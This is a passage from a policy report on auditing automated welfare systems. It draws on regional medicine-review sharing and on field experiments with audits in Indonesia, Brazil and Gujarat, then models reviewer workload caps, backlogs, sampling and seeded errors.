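A lack of independence can stop an audit, as can a lack of skill. The OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices in developing countries, examined the independence of these offices in *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026). Its subtitle indicates that it looks at informal factors beyond legal safeguards. For instance, a law may protect the head of an audit office from dismissal while the finance ministry delays the office's budget. Such an office might have a capable data specialist and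 still avoid auditing a welfare system that the president favours.

Poorer countries aren't always behind. The audit offices of Brazil and India have both checked individual benefit files and counted wrong decisions, which the twelve-country audit didn't attempt. Both are large institutions in large countries, and had staff who knew the benefits well. Malawi or Namibia would find it harder to keep a full team for work that comes up once or twice a year.

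Some audit offices have responded by writing down their methods and sharing them. The UK's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced a catalogue for auditing AI. It lists risks and the evidence to ask for at each stage, from data quality to changes made after a system goes live, and comes with a tool for collecting the evidence. An office with no AI specialist can use it to ask much better questions, but somebody still has to judge whether the answers are true and make decisions that a checklist can't, such as which of 400 grant applications to approve.

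### How southern African regulators share medicine reviews

Medicines regulators in southern Africa review products jointly. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began a joint scheme in October 2013 called ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. Their regulators had large backlogs, high staff turnover and too few people able to assess complex products. By 2024, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, all 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community took part, nine as active members that could carry out assessments.

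These regulators have published the kind of staff count that is missing for AI auditors. A survey in *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) found that Namibia and Malawi each had eight assessors in 2021, while Tanzania had 59. The nine active members assigned 94 assessors to the joint work, including 20 each from Zimbabwe and Tanzania but only four each from Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

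*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa, the Southern African Development Community Collaborative Medicines* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how countries in the scheme review medicines together. The manufacturer sends the same dossier, the file of evidence on a medicine's quality, safety and effects, to at least two active countries and pays each country's fee. A coordinator chooses one country to write the first review and another to write a second. The World Health Organization checks the quality of both reports, and assessors from the active countries discuss them at a quarterly meeting. The group agrees on a single list of questions for the manufacturer and usually makes a recommendation after two rounds. Each country then decides for itself whether to register the medicine. A country that took no part in the review can also use the report.

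The target is a median of nine months from the start of the joint review to the recommendation, including the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014, nine in each of the next three years, 18 in 2018, and nine again in the first ten months of 2019. For all 333 dossiers assessed by December 2021, the median was 12 months.

Those times leave out what each country does before and after the joint review. Slides from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) give a median of 1.5 months for the final national step, with a range of 0.2 to six months, based on data from only two countries. Adding that median to the 12 months gives a little over 13 months. In 2020, some member countries took more than 650 days, or about 21 months, to approve medicines through their own procedures. On these rough figures, the joint route is about eight months faster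 than the slowest national ones.

Only two of the nine regulators active in the scheme told Sithole and colleagues that the joint route led to faster approval, though all nine said it had improved their ability to assess medicines. The scheme's guidelines allow up to 300 days for the joint review and 90 days for the national decision, but *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports an industry survey in which no company had received its joint report on time.

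The national offices cause much of the delay. Their expert committees meet at different intervals, and some offices sent the agreed questions to the manufacturer late or not at all. Eight of the nine regulators said they had too few people for the joint work, and one complained that its office didn't count this work as part of the assessors' normal duties. Botswana still asks applicants for national forms and a full updated dossier after a positive recommendation (BOMRA, *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration of ZAZIBONA Collaborative Procedure Approved*, 2025). South Africa's regulator has moved towards closer cooperation, and SAHPRA (2026) describes a route that relies on assessments from a new "Centralised Procedure" under the scheme.

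A country can save more time by relying on a trusted regulator's completed review. Zambia approved lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, after 12 working days in November 2025, and Zimbabwe took 18, according to a press release in allAfrica's *Southern Africa*. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* reports that Zimbabwe approved two earlier HIV products in 133 and 159 days by relying partly on foreign regulators, compared with median times of 516 to 1,673 days between 2003 and 2015. These medicines were urgently needed and probably got priority, so ordinary products may take longer.

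### What audit offices could share

A tablet's chemistry is the same in Zambia and Namibia, so a second country learns little by repeating the laboratory review. Medicines still need some local checks. Suppliers quoted in *Factors contributing to human and veterinary medicine shortages in developing countries* said they have to do extra studies of how well a medicine keeps because of Namibia's climate classification. How well an AI system works depends much more on where it is used.

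In the car-matching example from Telangana, where 30 of every 1,000 households owned a car, about a quarter of the flags were wrong. In a poorer country where only five of every 1,000 households own one, the same software with the same 1% rate of wrong matches would flag about 15 in every 1,000, and two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. An accurate audit report from the richer country would therefore badly mislead the poorer one. Different spelling habits, older registers or busier reviewers could widen the gap.

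The next table estimates how much of an audit one office could do for others that use the same product. The day counts are illustrative.

| Step | Days for one audit | Days that one office could do for everyone | What stays local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the system | 20 | 2 | Purchase records and interviews |
| Gain access | 30 | 5 | National law, contracts and data |
| Test the outputs | 80 | 30 | Deciding real cases again |
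| Test the human review | 40 | 10 | Seeded errors in the local office |
| Follow up | 30 | 3 | Repeat sample and pressure on the ministry |
| Total | 200 | 50 | |

Five countries working alone would need 1,000 days for their AI audits. If they shared everything they could, they would do 50 days of work once and 150 in each country, or 800 in total, a saving of 20%. Suppose a full medicine review takes 20 days, a second review ten, and the national decision two. The five countries would spend 110 days working alone and 40 (not counting the meeting) under a scheme like ZaZiBoNa, a saving of 64%. Sharing finished reports therefore looks far less useful for AI systems than for medicines.

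Sharing specialists looks more promising. If 40 of the 200 days need somebody who can program and design tests, an office that audits one system a year can't justify a full-time post. Five such offices would together need 200 days of this work, nearly a full year for one person. This specialist could bring the test scripts and show local staff how to draw the sample, while local caseworkers decide the cases again in their own language and under their own law. If the law doesn't let a foreigner see personal files, local auditors could run the scripts and send her only the totals. A minister may also find it harder to put pressure on a specialist employed abroad, although the local audit office would still have to publish the result.

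ZaZiBoNa's experience suggests problems that a shared pool of auditors could face. Five of the nine regulators complained of an unequal workload, and an audit pool would probably also rely most on its strongest members. Some countries sent inexperienced assessors because their experienced ones weren't available, and Sithole and colleagues recommend separating training from reviews. Doing so would speed up an audit pool too, but it would give the weaker offices fewer chances to learn on a real case. Eight of the nine regulators wanted a regional unit to receive applications, allocate work and track deadlines. Audit offices sharing one specialist would need something similar, at least to decide whose audit comes first.

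Another difference from medicines is that a drug company supplies a dossier and pays a fee because it normally can't sell the drug otherwise, while a software supplier whose system is already running has little reason to help an auditor. Amnesty found this when it tried to test the matching program behind Telangana's system. This difference may be easier to remove, because governments have more influence before they buy. Several countries could agree not to buy benefit software unless the supplier provides test results, a working copy for auditors and a contract that allows seeded errors. One country could check the file for all of them, as a lead reviewer does for a medicine, so that each audit office could spend its time on the local records and reviewers. The countries have good reason to ask as a group, because a small country that asked for this alone might receive no bids.

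## Field experiments on audits in Indonesia, Brazil and India

Even a shared pool of specialists could audit only a few AI systems a year, so oversight depends heavily on how agencies behave when they know they might be audited. The four studies in this section concern village roads, municipal money and factory pollution. None involves AI, but they are useful because they measure what scarce auditors achieve in weak administrations. In each study, the extra scrutiny was assigned at random, which makes its effects much easier to identify.

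### Indonesia: telling villages that auditors will come

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave each village about $8,800, more than a typical village's annual budget. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, selected at random by subdistrict, people learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

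To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and called the difference missing expenditure. Some sand blows off every truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

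About 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual audit odds, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit, a drop of nearly a third. The estimated drop for the roads alone is a little fragile, since it shrinks to 4.8 percentage points in one of Olken's three statistical specifications, where it could be due to chance. When the culverts and retaining walls built with the roads are included, the drop is about nine points in all three.

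The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. Some villages had already been audited during construction, but they did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered, therefore seems to have reduced the theft.

A fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because audits seldom produced proof of theft and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors found a fault in 90% of villages, but it was usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper tenders. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in their villages when they expected an audit.

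Some officials may have switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Overall, only 30% of households had such work. Olken finds some evidence against the innocent explanation that relatives work harder.

He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages his team distributed 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing expenditure fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, which could be chance. This average conceals two differences:

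- Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials. Workers who came to the meetings could fight for their own pay, while a thicker layer of gravel would benefit everyone a little.
- Comment forms reduced missing expenditure by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads did, probably because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

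Olken suggests that citizen monitoring may work better for private goods such as subsidised food, where each person has a stake in getting their share. A family that loses its ration card has a much stronger reason to complain than a villager whose road was built too thin, so the weak average result may understate what claimants could contribute to an audit of a benefit system. For the same reason, India's social audits may be better at uncovering unpaid wages than overpriced cement.

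An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken thinks a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might have achieved most of the gain. If a 25% chance had achieved half of it, the state would have spent $84 per village to prevent $234 of theft, twice the return per dollar of auditing every village. His experiment can't confirm this because it only compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance.

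### Brazil: auditing towns by lottery

Evidence on lower odds of an audit comes from Brazil. Its federal comptroller's office (CGU) began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks checking a random selection of federally funded projects. They can't add projects themselves and need headquarters' approval to follow up other signs of corruption.

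The lottery draws some towns more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare towns already audited with towns facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns. They measured corruption by counting irregularities that the CGU had classed as moderate or severe, such as payments to a contractor who had not won the tender.

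The 8% is only the effect of having been audited before. Towns in both groups knew about the lottery and faced similar odds of being selected, so the comparison leaves out any deterrent effect the programme has on all towns. The total effect could be much larger.

A past audit can change a mayor's behaviour because mayors don't know how likely another audit is. A town's chance of selection in a single lottery averaged 1.3%, but the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. Over a mayor's term, the chance of selection ranged from 8.6% in one state to 26.4% in another. Mayors also seem to learn from audits in neighbouring towns. In towns with local media, each additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%.

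A past audit also raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by 20%. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risk of punishment and of losing an election. In the model, expected legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and raising it by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the audit probability by 10% would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again. The 20% comes fairly directly from police and court records, but the other figures depend on how accurate the model is.

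Avis and colleagues found that audits had no effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medicines. Fear of prosecution can make a mayor steal less, but it doesn't teach staff how to store medicines. This is an important limit for audits of AI, because many of the errors described so far came from old records and careless matching rather than theft.

Most of the related studies they summarise point the same way. In 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that this raised the audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Olken's experiment, raising the audit risk by 96 percentage points reduced missing expenditure by about 31%. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but they give some support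 to Olken's guess that the first few points of audit risk matter most.

A less encouraging result comes from Puerto Rico, where Bobonis and colleagues found that audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds. Avis and colleagues note that Brazil's audits are random and therefore hard to anticipate. This may explain the difference, though the two programmes also differed in other ways.

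### Gujarat: auditors who depend on the plants they audit

The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the government. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The plant chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, which also goes to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

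These rules didn't produce honest reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants, mostly textile factories, where independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. If the plants had really kept their pollution just below the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

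Price competition made matters worse. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants. The reform started with three parts and gained a fourth in its second year. For each part, the last column of the table gives the problem that would probably have arisen if only the other parts had been in place.

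| Part of the reform | How it worked | Likely problem without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot | Plants would look for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency would bring in business |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | The fee might not cover the measurements, or the plant could withhold it after a bad report |
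| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings unannounced, typically about ten days later | Auditors could keep the higher fee and invent the readings |
| Pay for accuracy | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000 | Careful auditors would earn no more than careless ones |

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained simply by good auditors replacing bad ones.

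Pollution also fell at the plants in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities, its harshest measures, for less than 10% of readings up to one and a half times the limit, but for more than 70% of those over ten times the limit.

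The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every treated plant got the whole package and 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on each other, as the table suggests. For example, paying auditors a flat fee from a central fund does little good if the plant can still choose an auditor known for leniency.

There is weaker evidence on two of them, pay for accuracy and back-checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the treated plants but stayed flat at the others. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at untreated plants soon after an unexpected back-check of one of their clients, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative evidence. They also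 cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300, though they say these numbers are far from definitive. They measured results for only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the back-checks might start to collude with the auditors.

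### Gujarat: which plants to inspect

The same researchers also worked with the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, says the state had too few qualified inspectors for the number of polluting plants. The regulator used its discretion to decide which plants to visit and whom to punish. Outsiders might reasonably suspect inspectors of using this freedom to spare their friends or collect bribes.

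The experiment covered 960 plants. A random half received enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum. Each of these plants was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter and had a two-in-three chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three visits a year. The inspectors couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

The number of inspections doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute this mainly to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Their model of the regulator's choices suggests that half the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times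 as much as the same number of random ones.

The inspectors' local knowledge was therefore valuable, even though Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. Better monitoring data would have further improved its choices of whom to inspect. The result doesn't prove that discretion is safe elsewhere, since officials can also use it to spare someone from inspection.

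The Gujarat result seems to contradict those from Indonesia and Brazil, where random audits worked. The difference may be in what officials did with the findings. Random visits in Gujarat usually found plants that were only moderately dirty, which the regulator rarely punished severely. In Java, any village head could face embarrassment at a public meeting, whatever amount was missing.

An audit office can also combine random and targeted visits. Suppose it can visit 40 of 400 benefit offices a year, and 20 of the 400 approve nearly everything without reviewing it. A random selection of 40 would include two of those 20 on average. If the audit office instead used complaints and successful appeals to draw up a shortlist of 40, and the shortlist included ten of the 20, it would find all ten by visiting every office on the list. With 30 visits to shortlisted offices and ten to offices chosen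 at random, it would find about eight, but every benefit office would have some chance of a visit. Over several years, the random visits would also show whether the shortlist keeps missing a certain kind of office.

A shortlist based on override rates would be much less useful, because those rates are hard to interpret. The audit office would be choosing with even worse information than Gujarat's inspectors had.

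### Who would respond to an audit of an AI system

When an agency uses software to match names or score risk, an audit can deter only the people involved, mainly the agency's managers, the company that supplies the software and the officials who review its output. The software itself will make the same errors the day after the audit is announced.

Agency managers have a reason to fix a bad system before the auditors arrive if a bad report would have consequences for them. In Gujarat, the regulator had treated the old audit reports as a formality, and industry went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up. An audit of benefit software that ends with a list of recommendations could easily be treated as a formality too.

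Prosecution, which seems to account for most of the audits' effect in Brazil, would rarely be appropriate for a wrong refusal. A more natural penalty would be an order to reopen the affected cases and pay the arrears from the agency's own budget, so that the agency saves nothing by wrongly refusing people. Reading the error rate aloud in parliament might also help, as public readings did in the village meetings, but only if the minister cares what parliament thinks.

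The chance of an audit needn't be very high. If a small country has 12 important systems and audits three a year by lottery, each has a 25% chance of being audited, about the same as the 120 municipalities in the Brazilian experiment. At the 200 days per audit estimated earlier, three audits would take 600 days of work a year, or about three people. That seems feasible, especially with a shared specialist.

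A firm hired by a ministry or its supplier to certify the software is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. It will want to be hired again, and it may test very little so that it can charge less than its competitors. The obvious remedy is for the national audit office to choose the auditor by lot and pay it from a fund that all ministries pay into.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and engineering colleges did the back-checks. A country with only two firms that can test a machine-learning system gains little from choosing between them at random, and may have nobody left to check their work. Auditors from neighbouring countries could ease the shortage. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books, and someone auditing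 an AI system may need weeks just to get access to the data.

A second auditor with the same software version and case files can repeat a test of an AI system exactly, whereas a plant's smoke changes from day to day. But the supplier must not be able to prepare a special version for the test. Gujarat's plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, which is one reason to make back-checks unannounced.

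Officials who approve AI outputs without examining them resemble the auditors who skipped their measurements, because both save time by reporting on something they haven't checked. Back-checks should therefore be able to influence these officials.

Copying Gujarat's 20% rate would take far too much staff time, though. In the illustrative office with 20,000 cases a month, it would mean 4,000 back-checks. At 15 minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, nearly as much as the ten reviewers work in total. Checking 20 files per reviewer each month would take only 50 hours. If one output in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches 5% of the errors, her 20 files have an 86% chance of including at least one she missed. The chance would still be 64% for a colleague who catches half of the errors, so one missed error is weak evidence of a reviewer's effort. Over six months, the back-checks would find about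 11 missed errors for the first reviewer and six for the second, which is enough to tell them apart most of the time.

A penalty would still be unfair, and probably useless, if the reviewer has only 3.6 minutes per case. Gujarat's reform nearly doubled the audit fee, so auditors could afford to take the measurements even before anyone rewarded them for accuracy. The equivalent for a reviewer is more time per case. Without it, back-checks might shift her errors to decisions that the checkers don't look at, as audited villages may have moved from stealing materials to hiring relatives. If the office back-checks only approvals of benefits, she can protect herself by refusing more people.

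Deterrence also does little about honest mistakes, which may be the largest category of error in benefit systems. Brazil's audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. The threat of an audit can't make an agency fix a payroll register it doesn't know is out of date, so an auditor has to find the problem. Here auditing shared software can achieve more than auditing a road, because correcting one matching rule changes the result for every later applicant in every office that uses it. Somebody would still need to reopen the cases of people whom the old rule refused.

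## Matching the number of reviews to the reviewers available

An office that can't hire can only give its reviewers more time per case by sending them fewer cases. Two proposals from 2026 would make this a rule, one by capping each reviewer's load and the other by limiting how much work enters review.

### A ceiling on each reviewer's load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each period and level of risk. Supervisors would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If the load passes the maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause its less urgent work or add reviewers. The paper doesn't suggest a figure for the maximum or report any trial of such a limit.

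Medical laboratories have much more experience with such ceilings. Screeners check smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most smears have none. Under the American rule, reproduced on omb.report, a supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a second look at 10% of the cases the screener called negative. The supervisor reassesses the limit at least every six months, and nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The rule also forbids laboratories to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target, as the professional body ASCT (2012) noted in a public comment. A benefits office would need the same clause, because a manager could easily turn a maximum of 30 files a day into a quota.

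A screener who reads 100 slides in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites a study in which screeners' time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. Detection of abnormal findings fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, which would allow six minutes for each.

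American regulators raised the ceiling when machines began to help with screening. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that they allowed 200 slides a day with one semi-automated device and 170 with another. At 200 slides, a screener has 2.4 minutes for each. Another item in CAP Today argues that the faster pace cancels out the accuracy gained from the machine, and that most screeners can't reach the machine-assisted limits. A ministry that buys an AI assistant for its reviewers will probably be tempted to raise their ceiling too.

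*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from desk work, a study of patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. To set a ceiling on daily workload, the paper suggests plotting error rates against workload for each type of task and staying safely below the point where errors start to rise. An office that has never recorded its reviewers' errors would have to start by planting errors to see how many they miss, or with a guess.

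### Limits on what enters review

*Flow-by-Flow* is aimed at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets anybody submit far more text than before. Under its rule, the number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the total time reviewers have. The institution caps total review hours and carries unfinished work over to the next period. Submitters who exceed their allowance, or whose documents are unusually long by countable measures such as pages and claims, must take a slower route. In the paper's example, they wait in person for hours at an office that checks their identity. No one judges the content at this stage, because that would use the time the cap is meant to protect.

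The cap protects reviewers, but if the work admitted exceeds it on average, the backlog grows without limit and people in the queue wait longer and longer. In the paper's simulation, the whole design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but the simulation's parameters are assumptions and nobody has implemented the design.

Applied directly to welfare, it would make a claimant wait in an office because her file is long. The paper acknowledges that such burdens tend to fall on people with the fewest resources, and that limits are much harder to justify where access is a right. But in a benefits office, the agency's own software produces much of the work. South Africa's agency rechecks about 15 million people every month. It could check them every three months instead, or stop a batch once the month's refusals reach the number its reviewers can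 handle. Either limit would restrict the agency while leaving claimants free to apply.

Any such limit has to allow for busy periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated what share of events an automated fraud system would send to human reviewers. On one dataset the average was 46%, but the load still exceeded a review capacity of 50% in about 41% of the simulated periods. In the busiest periods, every event needed review.

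### An illustrative office

A hypothetical office has 12 reviewers, each with 120 usable hours a month, for a total of 86,400 minutes. Software decides the claims, and the reviewers examine every refusal but only a sample of approvals.

| Task | Cases a month | Minutes each | Minutes a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every refusal | 4,000 | 15 | 60,000 |
| Review random approvals | 300 | 15 | 4,500 |
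| Review seeded errors | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Back-check 10% of refusals | 400 | 30 | 12,000 |
| Total | | | 82,500 |

The plan fits within the available time but uses 95% of it, and queues are already long at that level of use. If one reviewer is ill for the whole month, the office loses 7,200 minutes and can't finish. The table also leaves out the time needed to invent the seeded errors.

Each refusal takes 18 minutes, counting its share of the back-checks, and the other two tasks take 10,500 minutes a month however many refusals there are. The office can therefore handle at most 4,216 refusals a month. If it wants to keep 15% of its time free for illness and busy weeks, it should limit the software to about 3,500 refusals a month.

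At 5,000 refusals, the work takes 100,500 minutes, which is 14,100 more than the reviewers have, or about two reviewers' time. A manager could make the plan fit by dropping the back-checks, which would cut the total to 85,500 minutes. The plan would still allot 15 minutes to every refusal, but the office would lose a check that helped keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### What happens to the refusals that don't fit

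Suppose refusals stay at 5,000 a month for a year. About 784 more arrive each month than the reviewers can handle. After a year, 9,408 people are waiting, and a new refusal takes about 2.2 months to reach a reviewer. The next table compares ways of dealing with this backlog. It uses the earlier South African figures of R370 a month for the grant and R500,000 a year for each reviewer, and assumes that one refusal in ten is wrong and that reviewers correct the wrong ones.

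| Rule | Effect in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gets paid while waiting | About 6,000 entitled people go without R2.3 million, roughly a month's grant each, until the state pays arrears |
| Everybody gets paid until review | The state pays out R22.6 million, of which R20.4 million goes to people who aren't entitled |
| The excess refusals take effect without review | About 940 entitled people lose R2.3 million between them, and recover it only if they appeal |
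| The office hires three more reviewers | Salaries cost R1.5 million and the queue stops growing |

If the state has promised to keep paying people until their cases are reviewed, hiring reviewers is by far its cheapest option. If it hasn't, leaving people in the queue costs it nothing until the arrears fall due, and letting refusals take effect without review may save it money permanently. A finance ministry will therefore have much more reason to fund reviewers if payments must continue, though it might also respond by tightening the eligibility rules.

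The comparison depends heavily on the error rate. If half the refusals were wrong, continued payment would send as much money to eligible people as to ineligible people. If one in ten were wrong, it would send nine times as much to ineligible people, and defenders of the rule would have to argue that losing a grant hurts a poor family far more than a mistaken payment hurts the treasury. That is often true, but R20 million would also pay for many grants.

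Continued payment makes most sense for people who already receive a benefit, like the families in Telangana who learned at the ration shop that the state had cancelled their cards. For new applicants, it would mean a couple of months of payments to anyone who fills in the form, which would soon attract people who know they don't qualify. A smaller emergency payment might be a reasonable compromise. The state could try to recover money from people who turn out not to qualify, but that would leave poor households in debt because of the state's own delay.

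The office can also limit its use of the software, as the Australian framework proposes. Postponing a check on an existing recipient costs the state about as much as continued payment, since the person stays on the rolls either way. But postponement spares recipients a letter threatening to stop their grant, and the office can choose to postpone the checks that have found the fewest ineligible people.

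Oregon has recently tried both a ceiling and a default rule in public defense, where the state provides lawyers to defendants who can't afford them. In February 2026, a county judge ruled that two nonprofit defender offices could turn down cases beyond their capacity (Bartholomew, 2026, *2 public defense nonprofits allowed to limit caseloads, Oregon judge rules*). Earlier that month, the Oregon Supreme Court (2026) ruled that courts must generally dismiss the charges when a defendant has gone without a lawyer for 60 days in a misdemeanor case or 90 days in a felony case, although prosecutors can bring the charges again.

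This shifts the burden of the shortage from the defendant to the state and to victims. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that more than 1,400 cases could end this way and quoted two district attorneys who wrote, "Our house is on fire". The number of people without a lawyer fell from 3,895 in May 2025 to 1,122 a year later (Oregon Public Defense Commission, 2026), but the ruling can't be the only cause, because the number had been falling for months before it. Caseload limits can also be relaxed under pressure. A plan described by the Oregon Legislature allowed experienced lawyers to exceed theirs voluntarily.

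### How many cases a sample needs

The illustrative office reviews 300 approvals a month, and the number would be about the same whether it approved 16,000 claims or 16 million. The chance that a randomly drawn case is wrong equals the share of wrong cases, however many cases there are. If a share p of all approvals is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. An office that finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

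If 5% of the sample is wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or about 2.5 percentage points either way. For an office with only 3,000 approvals, it shrinks slightly, to 2.3 points. The 300 reviews take 75 hours, less than one reviewer's month, and would give an equally precise estimate for a national system with millions of recipients. Sampling is therefore especially useful to an office with few staff and many decisions.

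These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she catches only half of them, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2% instead of 1%. Even a 1% error rate would affect 160,000 people out of 16 million. And 300 cases will include only about 15 from a group that makes up 5% of applicants, far too few to show whether the software treats that group worse.

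Reviewing a sample of decisions helps estimate how common errors are, but corrects only the errors in the sample. The office therefore reviews every refusal, because a person wrongly refused may have nothing to live on, and samples only approvals, where the person has been paid even if the decision was wrong.

### Making seeded errors hard enough

To estimate the true error rate from the observed one, the office needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss, and asking reviewers how many they think they miss won't help much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI programmer. The participants were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

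With 400 seeded errors a month, the office can measure its overall detection rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer sees only 33 of those errors, so the margin on her own rate is about 17 points if she catches half. Over six months that margin shrinks to seven points, which is enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

The planted errors must also be hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test whether AI systems would find them. The first errors were so basic that the systems found them immediately. Making the test harder required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A benefits office could likewise remove the page of a dismissal letter that gives the date. Otherwise reviewers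 may find planted misspellings but still miss the errors that cause people to lose their grants.

Past cases are a more realistic source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests giving people plenty of time to decide them, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch at their normal workload.

Seeding will probably make the measured detection rate too high, though, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter, and seeding makes errors more common. If only 1% of real refusals are wrong, 400 seeded errors among 4,000 refusals raise the error rate among the refusals that reviewers see to 10%. The office also needs to include some refusals known to be correct, because a reviewer who reverses everything would catch every seeded error.

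### Sorting cases by risk

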